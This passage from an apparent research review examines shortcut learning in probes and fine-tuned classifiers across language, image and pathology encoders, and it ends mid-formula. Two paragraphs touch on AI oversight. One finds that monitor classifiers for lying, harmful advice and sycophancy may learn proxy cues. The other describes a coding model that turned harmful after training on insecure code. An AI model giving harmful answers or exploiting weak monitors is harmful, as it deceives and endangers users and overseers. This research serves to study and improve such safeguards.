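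### Why probes and fine-tuned models choose differently

A short calculation explains the probe's choices. Let m be the average activation over all passages. Suppose that the first feature adds a vector a when it is present and subtracts a when it is absent, and that the second does the same with a vector b. In training the two features always agree, so the class averages are m + a + b and m − a − b. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights points along the difference between these averages, which is the direction a + b. A test passage with the first feature but not the second has an average activation of m + a − b. Measured from m, its score is

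(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The terms that mix a and b cancel, leaving one number for each feature, as in the rating model. The probe's prediction matches the feature with the longer vector, much as the max-margin classifier favoured a large background cue. If a is five times as long as b, the first feature's number is larger than the second's by 24|b|².

The measured strengths agree well with this calculation. A probe's strength for a feature depended mostly on how far the feature moved the average activation, even for odd features such as text in capitals or with digits in place of letters. The calculation also gives the same margin if the training correlation is reversed, and in the experiments reversing it rarely changed which feature a probe used.

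With fine-tuning, reversing the correlation sometimes did change which feature the model learned. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but it learned confidence when confident passages were sad and hesitant ones were happy. Results were also unstable when the two features had similar strength, and in about 40% of those runs the fine-tuned model gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Assigning each feature a single strength cannot account for either result.

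The features' strengths also ranked differently under the two training methods, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation between their margins in individual contests was only 0.52. Many artificial marks were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that fine-tuning teaches the model to attend to a single informative token, which averaging over a long passage dilutes. Consistent with this, activations at the last token before the answer predicted fine-tuning strength better than passage averages did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.63.

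A probe on passage averages can therefore miss a shortcut that fine-tuning would find. It is less clear whether fine-tuning can miss a shortcut that a probe would find. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* describes a way to search for spurious features with linear probes, and reports that features found this way persisted after full fine-tuning. Its datasets include online comments, clinical notes and photographs.

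It is also unclear how much of the ranking comes from pretraining, because the researchers didn't report results for an untrained network. Putting a passage in capitals changes most of its tokens, so it would probably move the activations of an untrained network too. Among pretrained models, the ranking varied little. On a sample of 100 pairs, probes on four other models ranked the features almost identically to probes on Qwen3-1.7B, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. These models ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two came from other developers. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. Switching among these models would hardly change which cue a probe relies on.

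### Steering the choice

When a classifier favours another feature over the intended one, naming the intended feature in the prompt can help. For example, the researchers told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this made the classifier rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had favoured another feature. It relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because it already relied on them almost as much as it could.

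The instruction hardly changed the passage-averaged probe's output, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced every token in it. Naming the feature changed the fine-tuned model's answer but had little effect on the model's representation of the passage, which is the linear probe's only input.

Making the losing feature more extreme similarly moved the margin much more with fine-tuning (about 3.7 on average) than with probes (about 0.2), and it changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, one test passage claimed that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Every sentence was false, but the tone was flat, and the classifier put the passage with the unemotional, truthful ones at odds of about 270 to 1.

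Lying, harmful advice, references to being an AI, and sycophancy were among the weakest of the 37 features. Sycophancy here means going along with a user's false claim instead of correcting it. Their weakness is a problem for people who train classifiers to monitor AI systems. If every example of sycophancy in the training data involves a user looking for validation, the classifier may learn to detect such users instead. In a model with 27 billion parameters, these features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice, and naming them in the prompt worked well.

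Counterexamples helped with both training methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. In the earlier calculation for bird photographs, the cue's influence likewise depends on how many minority examples the head has to memorise. Lovering, Warstadt and their colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of a fixed size, so their results can't show whether number or share matters more.

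The researchers also tried adding only one of the two missing combinations. To teach the classifier about code, for example, they could add Spanish prose, labelled as prose, and test on English code. The classifier then got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the cue was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7, and most of the failures involved features such as lying.

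An AI system ran many of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers consider the project slightly less rigorous than an interim report from a research training programme, and they worry most about how they generated the passages. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The results for probes deserve more confidence than those for fine-tuning, because a simple calculation predicts them and they carry over to other models almost unchanged.

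### The angle between the task and the shortcut

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes a different warning sign. While fine-tuning a model, Singh fits one linear probe for the task and another for the cue, then computes the absolute cosine similarity between their weights, which is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular. Singh reasons that a cue does the most harm when its direction overlaps with the task's, even if a probe could detect the cue equally well without the overlap.

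Singh tested this by training two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One cue was capitalisation, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" for positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. When 99% of the training reviews had the capitalisation cue, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% without the cue in training. The prefix lowered accuracy less, and Gemma still reached 84.2%.

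In a second set of runs, Singh used more training data and added a penalty that discourages overlap between the two directions. A third task used a natural cue, the word overlap that caused BERT's error in the example of the lawyer and the judge. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the cue is absent or uninformative.

| Cue, in 99% of training data | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
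|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the cosine similarity for capitalisation was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the prefix, it was below 0.01 in both models, although a probe could still detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that detectability alone does not predict harm, and that the cosine similarity shows when a penalty is worth using.

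The first conclusion fits Klein's results on probes for occupation, but the second needs more support. All four gains in the table are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a strange coincidence in separate training runs. Singh used a single random seed for the reported results and included curves for three more seeds in an appendix, but labeled them "illustrative".

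The angles are also uncertain. For the film reviews, Singh fitted each probe on only 100 examples, while Llama's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so many directions would separate the examples equally well. In Singh's charts for the first set of runs, the similarity for the prefix is roughly 0.1, about the same as for word overlap, yet the penalty helped with word overlap but not with the prefix.

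The way Singh tested the two cues may also explain why one did more harm than the other. Ordinary text is mostly lower case, and the usual release of this review dataset is entirely lower case. A classifier that has learned to call lower-case text positive would therefore call every unaltered review positive and be wrong about half the time, which would explain the accuracy of 49.0%. Removing the prefix, by contrast, leaves no cue for either label. A fairer comparison would add the positive prefix to negative reviews.

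Perpendicular directions would not prove that a classifier ignores the cue, either. In Klein's example, the task (T) and the cue (N) have separate coordinates, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0, but a classifier that outputs T + 0.5N uses both. The angle compares two probes, so it doesn't measure how much a separate classifier relies on the cue.

Singh planted all the film-review cues in the fine-tuning data and did not vary the pretraining, so these experiments do not show whether a model inherits the overlap from pretraining or acquires it during fine-tuning.

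### Swapping instruction data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, directly compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning on cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement familiar from human psychology. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating the bias that people typically show.

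Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with example responses, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had previously fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each collection, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. This design tests whether biases come from the instructions, in which case models trained on the same collection should have similar biases, or from pretraining, in which case models with the same pretrained base should.

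The 32 biases did not all behave the same way, as three of the average scores show:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect (choosing differently when equivalent options are worded differently) and belief bias (judging arguments by how believable they are) depended on the pretrained model. Loss aversion depended on the instruction-tuning data. Some scores varied widely with the random seed. For example, OLMo's scores for preferring the status quo were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs trained on Tulu-2.

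Over all 32 biases, pretraining mattered more than instructions. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32 dimensions and measured the distances between points. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, while the difference for instructions was 4%. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart, was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by instructions, so the groups overlapped a lot in both cases.

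To save computing time, they trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, which might have understated the influence of fine-tuning. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned on shared instruction data. The comparison between OLMo and T5 cannot show which part of pretraining is responsible, because the models differ in architecture and size as well as training text.

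These results concern the answers that models generate, not classifiers fitted to labelled examples of a new task. The experiments therefore had no cue that could agree or disagree with a label, and no new head that could give the cue more or less weight. Instruction tuning keeps the output layer from pretraining, while a classifier usually gets a new one. A model prone to anchoring might still make a good encoder for classifying film reviews. Still, the results make it more plausible that fine-tuning leaves many of a large language model's pretrained tendencies in place.

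Fine-tuning can also give a model new tendencies. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied a coding model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. In their account, the training examples combined the task of writing insecure code with the manner of a malicious author, and the model learned both. They fine-tuned the model once to find the main direction in which its weights changed, then restarted fine-tuning while blocking changes along that direction. This removed the harmful answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. The method is designed to leave the pretrained weights along that direction unchanged, so it would not remove a reliance inherited from pretraining.

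## Comparing image encoders by the reliance of the classifiers built on them

Classifiers built on different image encoders rely on different cues. For example, text in a photograph misleads classifiers built on CLIP more than those built on other encoders. Classifiers built on larger encoders tend to rely less on an object's surroundings, but more pretraining data has not had that effect. The reasons are hard to establish because released encoders usually differ in several ways at once.

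### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two encoders fairly, a researcher has to train both classifiers on the same target data, with the same kind of head, and tune each one's settings with equal effort. Identical settings can make the comparison unfair. If one encoder's features are ten times as large as another's, its head needs weights only a tenth as large to give the same scores. The squares of those weights add up to a hundredth as much, so an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength is effectively a hundred times weaker. Since a strong penalty can push a head towards the cue, the encoder with the smaller features could look worse only because of their scale.

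Preprocessing raises a similar problem. Holstege and colleagues point out that standardisation depends on the coordinates an encoder uses for its features, while whitening does not. If one encoder's features are an invertible linear transformation of another's, exact whitening leads to the same classifier for both, but an ordinary probe might use the background with only one of them. Whitening is therefore suited to comparing what the features contain, while an ordinary probe shows what most builders will get. On Waterbirds, the choice between whitening and standardisation mattered more than many differences between encoders.

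The test data also have to break the link between the cue and the label. On an ordinary test set, responding strongly to the cue can help an encoder, as it did for the encoders with planted JPEG cues.

The hardest part is allowing for differences in ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier built on encoder A falls from 95% accuracy to 85% on new data where the cue no longer predicts the label, and one built on encoder B falls from 75% to 70%. A's classifier loses more but is still far more accurate on the new data. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure called effective robustness, which allows for this by comparing a classifier's accuracy on the new data with the accuracy expected from its ordinary accuracy. If classifiers with 95% ordinary accuracy typically score 80% on the new data, A's classifier is 5 points better than expected. Few of the studies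 below make such an adjustment.

### Text on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for cues that make an encoder treat two images as similar. Their preprint came out in 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.)

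In their medical example, Kauffmann and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images from before the pandemic, all COVID-negative. A collection on the code-sharing site GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images. They trained a linear support vector machine (a max-margin classifier that tolerates some errors) on frozen features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions.

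This is the COVID-19 classifier mentioned at the beginning. Its balanced accuracy of 88.6% is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images. It classified every NIH test image correctly. It wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images, but there were only 25 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which works backwards through the network to divide the similarity of two images among pairs of image regions. Much of the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays came from text and other annotations on both images. Heatmaps of the classifier's decisions also highlighted annotations. Marks in the upper right corner, for example, counted as evidence against COVID. Most of the negative training images came from NIH, and their annotations did not match those on GitHub's negative images, so the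 classifier often misclassified the GitHub negatives.

This is good evidence that the classifier relied on annotations, but weaker evidence that it inherited this reliance from the encoder. In the training data, 62% of the GitHub images were positive and none of the NIH images were. With any encoder that distinguished the two sources, the head could have used the difference to predict the labels. Kauffmann and colleagues report results only for PubMedCLIP on this task, so we can't compare it with other encoders.

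### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Their experiments on ordinary photographs do compare encoders, all four of which are ResNet-50s. Three are CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins matches altered copies of an image, as SimCLR does, but uses a different mechanism to keep the encoder from giving every image the same features. The fourth, the baseline, was trained to predict ImageNet labels.

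Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each encoder to recognise eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet. Some photographs of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner, and photographs of certain fish often show a person holding the catch. To test for reliance on logos, they pasted a similar logo onto all 400 truck test images. For the fish, they kept only test images with people and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer predicted the kind of fish. They also report accuracy on fish images without people. All figures in the table are percentages.

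| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo result is convincing because the pictures are identical except for the logo, and only CLIP's classifier lost more than a point. On the altered images, 55.1% of its errors came from labeling other kinds of truck as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

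Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. This raised accuracy on images with logos to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original images at 85.2%. The target data had not changed, so the earlier loss must have depended on how CLIP responds to text. Removing 20 feature maps lowered both accuracies to 81.2%.

The fish results are harder to interpret. Every encoder's classifier was less accurate on both the images with people and the images without people than on the full test set. A plain average can't be higher than both of its parts, so the reweighting must have caused some of these drops. SimCLR's classifier was about as accurate without people as with them. Only the Barlow Twins classifier was clearly less accurate with people, by 5.5 points. After reweighting, the test images with people have an effective sample size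 of at most 160, so differences of three or four points could easily be chance.

The pattern of errors gives some further support. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of the misclassified images with people were assigned to the six classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences to each encoder's pretraining task. SimCLR and Barlow Twins match different crops of one photograph. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops, which is enough to match them, while a logo in the corner is often cropped out. This fits the results of Saha and colleagues, who found that a planted patch had little effect on MoCo v2 when it appeared in only one of the two copies of an image. CLIP matches photographs with captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps to identify the right caption.

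They conclude that such shortcuts come less from the data than from the learning method. The comparison does not establish this, because CLIP also learned from different images. The supervised baseline also had an advantage, since its ImageNet labels included these kinds of truck and fish. Supervised pretraining does not rule out the logo shortcut either, since earlier researchers found it in supervised classifiers of garbage trucks.

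Kauffmann and colleagues also tested PatchCore, which finds manufacturing defects by comparing a product's features, extracted by a frozen pretrained network, with those of flawless examples. When they shrank the test photographs with better software, which smooths out high-frequency noise, PatchCore's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The score of a simpler detector that compares raw pixels fell further, from 0.92 to 0.80, so this kind of failure can occur without a pretrained encoder.

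### Objects in unusual company

Gairola and colleagues measured reliance on context in five families of models, including the DINOv3 classifiers described earlier. They scored how typical each pair of objects is with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)).

Here p(a) is the share of COCO training images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score runs from −1 for objects that never appear together to 1 for objects that always do. If two objects each appear in 10% of images, the score is 0 when they appear together in 1% of images, the rate expected by chance, and about 0.54 when they appear together in 5%.

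The researchers used this score to pick out each object's most and least typical companions. In COCO photographs, performance was lower in unusual company for every family:

| Model | How it classifies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, large version | object detector trained on COCO | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | detector guided by text prompts | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 8.6 |
| CLIP | text prompts | 9.5 |
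| OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) | text prompts | 11.0 |

These figures show that the problem is widespread, but they can't be used to rank the encoders. Gairola and colleagues use different performance measures across families and compare results only within a family. The training also differs, since the DINOv3 head was trained on COCO while CLIP and OpenCLIP used no COCO labels.

Part of the gap also depends on how unusual pairs are identified. When the researchers identified them by co-occurrence in another photo collection, Objects365, the gaps on COCO shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points in the models they rechecked, but none disappeared.

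Their 5,523 generated scenes each contain a main object and up to five other objects. To check that the objects were recognisable, the researchers asked people to name everything they saw in 200 scenes from an early version. People named 98.3% of the main objects that appeared alone and 97.3% of those shown with objects they never appear with in COCO. For a fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier, the figure fell from 98.0% to 67.0% between these two conditions.

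The next table shows how much lower DINOv3 classifiers scored on unusual scenes. When the object is alone, only the background varies. The average also includes scenes with one or three companion objects.

| Training method | Object alone | Two companions | Four companions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 10.8 | 22.4 | 37.2 | 23.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.7 | 25.0 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
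| Linear probe, unusual objects pasted in | 7.5 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, unusual objects pasted in | −2.4 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Ordinary probing and fine-tuning had similar averages, but fine-tuning eliminated the gap for objects alone against an unusual background and slightly increased it for objects with several unusual companions. One would expect this if fine-tuning strengthens whatever predicts the labels in COCO, where companions are often informative.

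Pasting unusual objects into the probe's training images removed about three quarters of its average gap without changing the encoder, and lowered its overall F1 on COCO only from 74.6 to 73.0. So most of the gap came from how the head weighted the features. Gairola and colleagues suspect that the remaining 6 points reflect associations between objects that are encoded in the features and that no linear head can undo. In support of this, random pasting left a gap of 8.1 points with frozen features but none with full fine-tuning, so the unusual scenes do not seem to be harder in themselves.

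As with full fine-tuning, computer-generated cutouts may explain some of this benefit. The probe's score on typical scenes also rose, from 63.5 to 74.1, which suggests that it partly learned to recognise generated objects. With cutouts from real photographs only, its gap was 9.2 points. Pasting unusual objects reduced the probe's gap in real photographs from 8.6 to 5.9 points on COCO and from 18.0 to 15.0 on Objects365.

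### Backgrounds in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO features

On Waterbirds, the ranking of encoders depends a good deal on the head. Rammohan and colleagues found that the largest DINOv2 encoder led the smallest in worst-group accuracy by 20.1 points with an ordinary head and by 6.0 points with a balanced one. A medium-sized encoder with 86 million parameters reached 94.0% with a balanced head, only 2.4 points behind the largest.

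The choice of dataset can reverse a ranking of encoders. Rammohan and colleagues also tested a large OpenCLIP model that chooses between text prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | DINOv2, largest, linear probe | OpenCLIP, text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 46.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 77.7 | 82.0 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 52.4 | 82.1 |
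| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 76.8 | 88.8 |

Text prompts require no training on the target data, so OpenCLIP could not learn a shortcut from that data. Its low score on Waterbirds must come from pretraining or the choice of prompts. The DINOv2 head, however, could learn a shortcut from each of these datasets. Rammohan and colleagues suggest that OpenCLIP does well on cats and dogs because it already has strong associations with those words, while a new head starts with none. The comparison is therefore as much between two ways of building a classifier as between two encoders.

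Other recent work has similar limits. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that, in a test of five runs, Automatic Feature Reweighting reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with features from a convolutional version of CLIP. This result isn't comparable with the DINOv2 figures because the head was fitted differently. The paper also reports results with SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder, that are consistent with those for CLIP, but they come from pictures of vehicles.

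*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It uses the same text prompts and frozen image features for three encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B collection, and SigLIP. Their raw scores are still not comparable, because SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately and adds a learned bias of −12.9, while CLIP compares captions with each other and has no such bias. The paper describes the encoders as having different pretraining recipes, so a difference between them could come from the images, the objective or both.

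*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses a small ResNet, a CLIP transformer, a large ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. These encoders differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so comparing them is useful for testing whether a finding holds widely, but not for explaining why one encoder passes on a shortcut and another doesn't.

### Robustness after fine-tuning

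An encoder that is robust when frozen may not stay robust after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues trained a network on one of eight ImageNet variants, which included sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs, and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, for vision transformers of the same size. All of them had received further training on ImageNet before the experiment, so they started with a classifier for its classes.

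| Pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Linear probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, strong augmentation | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, strong augmentation | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI, 400 million image-text pairs | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion image-text pairs | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

The two networks pretrained on image-text pairs began with the highest average accuracy on these variants, about 60%. Full fine-tuning cut this to just over 20%, about half the accuracy of the ImageNet-1K network. Training a linear probe first hardly helped, although it had worked well in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

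Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a LAION model on only a few images per class sharply reduced its accuracy, and changing the learning rate or the length of training did not prevent this. The CLIP objective alone does not explain the drop, because fine-tuning lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points for a CLIP model pretrained on 12 million image-text pairs and by 2.6 points for one pretrained on 15 million, but by 24.1 points for OpenAI's more extensively pretrained model with the same architecture. The researchers do not know why extensive pretraining has this effect.

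These results concern robustness in general. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, so the networks seem to have lost much of their ability to recognise objects. That loss could make a classifier rely more on a shortcut in the target data, but the benchmark does not test for reliance on any particular cue.

### Separating data, size and objective

Gairola and colleagues used their generated scenes to test the effects of pretraining data amount and encoder size separately. The CLIP models classified images using text prompts, while the DINO encoders used linear probes, so the gaps are comparable only within a row.

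| Change | Encoders | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| More data | CLIP to OpenCLIP | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| More data | DINOv1 to DINOv2 to DINOv3 | 19.3 → 21.5 → 23.9 |
| Larger encoder | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | 16.5 → 11.0 |
| Larger encoder | DINOv3, ViT-S to ViT-H+ | 28.1 → 19.8 |

More data did not narrow the gap in either family, but it is less clear that more data widened it. DINOv1 was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion, though the training method also changed between versions. The wider gap could also partly reflect higher accuracy on typical scenes. The DINOv3 probe's score fell from 63.5 on typical scenes to 39.6 on unusual ones, a loss of 23.9 points, or 38%. The DINOv1 probe's gap of 19.3 points would be the same proportional loss if it scored about 51 on typical scenes.

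The newest encoder looks better on general robustness tests. According to *DINOv3*, its linear probes outperformed those of DINOv2 by 10 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. But that comparison uses the largest version of each encoder, while Gairola and colleagues compared versions of similar size. An encoder can also get better at recognising unfamiliar renderings of an object without relying less on what usually appears with it.

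The evidence that size helps is stronger, because it agrees with the Waterbirds results for DINOv2. On scenes with objects that never appear together in COCO, the DINOv3 probe's F1 rose from 19.0 with the smallest encoder to 52.8 with the largest in the comparison. Increasing size still did not close the gap, and OpenCLIP improved little beyond the second-largest model. The OpenCLIP comparison also changes the width of the patches the encoder divides an image into, from 32 pixels to 14.

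Rammohan and colleagues compared two more closely matched pairs of encoders, but they measured where the encoders' attention fell, not how classifiers built on them behave. DINO and DeiT share an architecture and training images and differ only in their objective. DINO, which learned without labels, concentrated its attention on the main object much better than DeiT, which learned from ImageNet labels. The second pair consists of two CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different training data. On Waterbirds, the point of highest attention was on or near the bird in 81.5% of images for the LAION model and 17.2% for OpenAI's.

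Attention is a poor measure of reliance. Larger DINOv2 encoders attended less to the main object than smaller ones did, yet linear probes on the largest encoder were much more robust on Waterbirds. A more direct test of how the pretraining objective affects reliance would fit the same heads on DINO and DeiT features, using biased target data, and then change the background behind each bird.

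## Hospital and scanner signatures in medical image encoders

The best-documented natural case of inherited shortcuts is in pathology. Researchers can identify an image's source hospital from the features of every pathology encoder they have tested. When hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, classifiers built on these encoders often rely on the hospital, though how much varies widely between encoders.

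### Why pathology is a good test case

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. A laboratory stains each slice, usually with the dyes hematoxylin and eosin, and a scanner turns it into an image. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* notes that the colours depend on the staining protocol, dye concentration, tissue processing and scanner, and that they vary even within one laboratory. Together these differences give each hospital's images a recognisable signature.

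The signature can become a shortcut because hospitals see different mixes of disease. If a cancer centre supplies most of the malignant slides in a dataset and a general hospital most of the benign ones, the signature predicts the diagnosis. Most builders keep the encoder frozen, so a linear head can learn the signature directly from the encoder's features. They do this because one slide yields thousands of small patches, and extracting their features once takes much less compute than fine-tuning an encoder that may have a billion parameters. Public datasets record which hospital each slide came from, so researchers can study the signature without labelling the slides by hospital themselves.

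### The robustness index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten encoders on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. Logistic regression on the frozen features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

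They also introduced the robustness index, which compares how strongly biology and hospital shape the features. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. Adding up over all patches, they computed

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Virchow2 was the only encoder with an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow2's predecessor, Virchow, both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Even an encoder with random features would score about 1, because two random patches in this dataset are as likely to share a cancer type as to share a centre.

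De Jong and colleagues then looked at the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier on breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of the neighbours responsible for a wrong label would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it was over 95% among the closest such neighbours. When the classifier mislabelled a patch, it therefore tended to have matched it to patches of the other cancer type from the same hospital.

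A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every direction in the features, while a linear head can give little weight to those that encode the hospital. But logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of their hospital. This suggests that hospital signatures affect linear heads too, although some patches may be hard for any classifier.

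### PathoROB

De Jong and researchers from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and other institutions built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, and published it in June 2026. It contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. Linear probes on the features of 20 encoders identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

PathoROB uses a different robustness index. It ignores neighbours that share both the tissue class and the hospital, or neither, because they don't show which of the two made the features similar. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS the number with another class from the same hospital. The index is

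SO / (SO + OS),

which runs from 0, where hospital dominates, to 1, where biology does.

The two indices can differ widely for the same set of neighbours. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 30 share both class and hospital, 5 share only the class, 10 share only the hospital and 5 share neither. The 2025 index is 35/40, or 0.88, which looks nearly balanced, while the PathoROB index is 5/15, or 0.33.

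Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). BIFOLD reports that encoders trained on images and text also did well. This may be because captions usually describe the tissue rather than the scanner, but the encoders differ in many other ways.

Features can still encode the hospital when the index is high. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports both the index and how well the features predict the hospital on PathoROB's Camelyon dataset, which contains lymph-node patches with and without breast cancer from two Dutch hospitals. The table gives the balanced accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers for tumour and for hospital, then the PathoROB index.

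| Encoder | Tumour | Hospital | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 |
| DINOv2 (ordinary photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 |

All six encoders' features contain information about both the tumour and the hospital, but the encoders differ greatly in which one dominates. DINOv2 was not trained specifically for pathology, yet its features also reveal the hospital. Features can therefore carry hospital information without pretraining on pathology slides, and some of this information might be present even in the features of an untrained network.

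Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in the PathoROB index. On Camelyon it considers only 11 neighbours per patch, and for most patches none of these is an SO or OS neighbour. The index therefore rests on 10% to 46% of the patches, and on a different subset for each encoder. As an alternative, they searched outwards from every patch until they had found its five nearest SO patches, at an average distance d_SO, and its five nearest OS patches, at an average distance d_OS. They then calculated the margin

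(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

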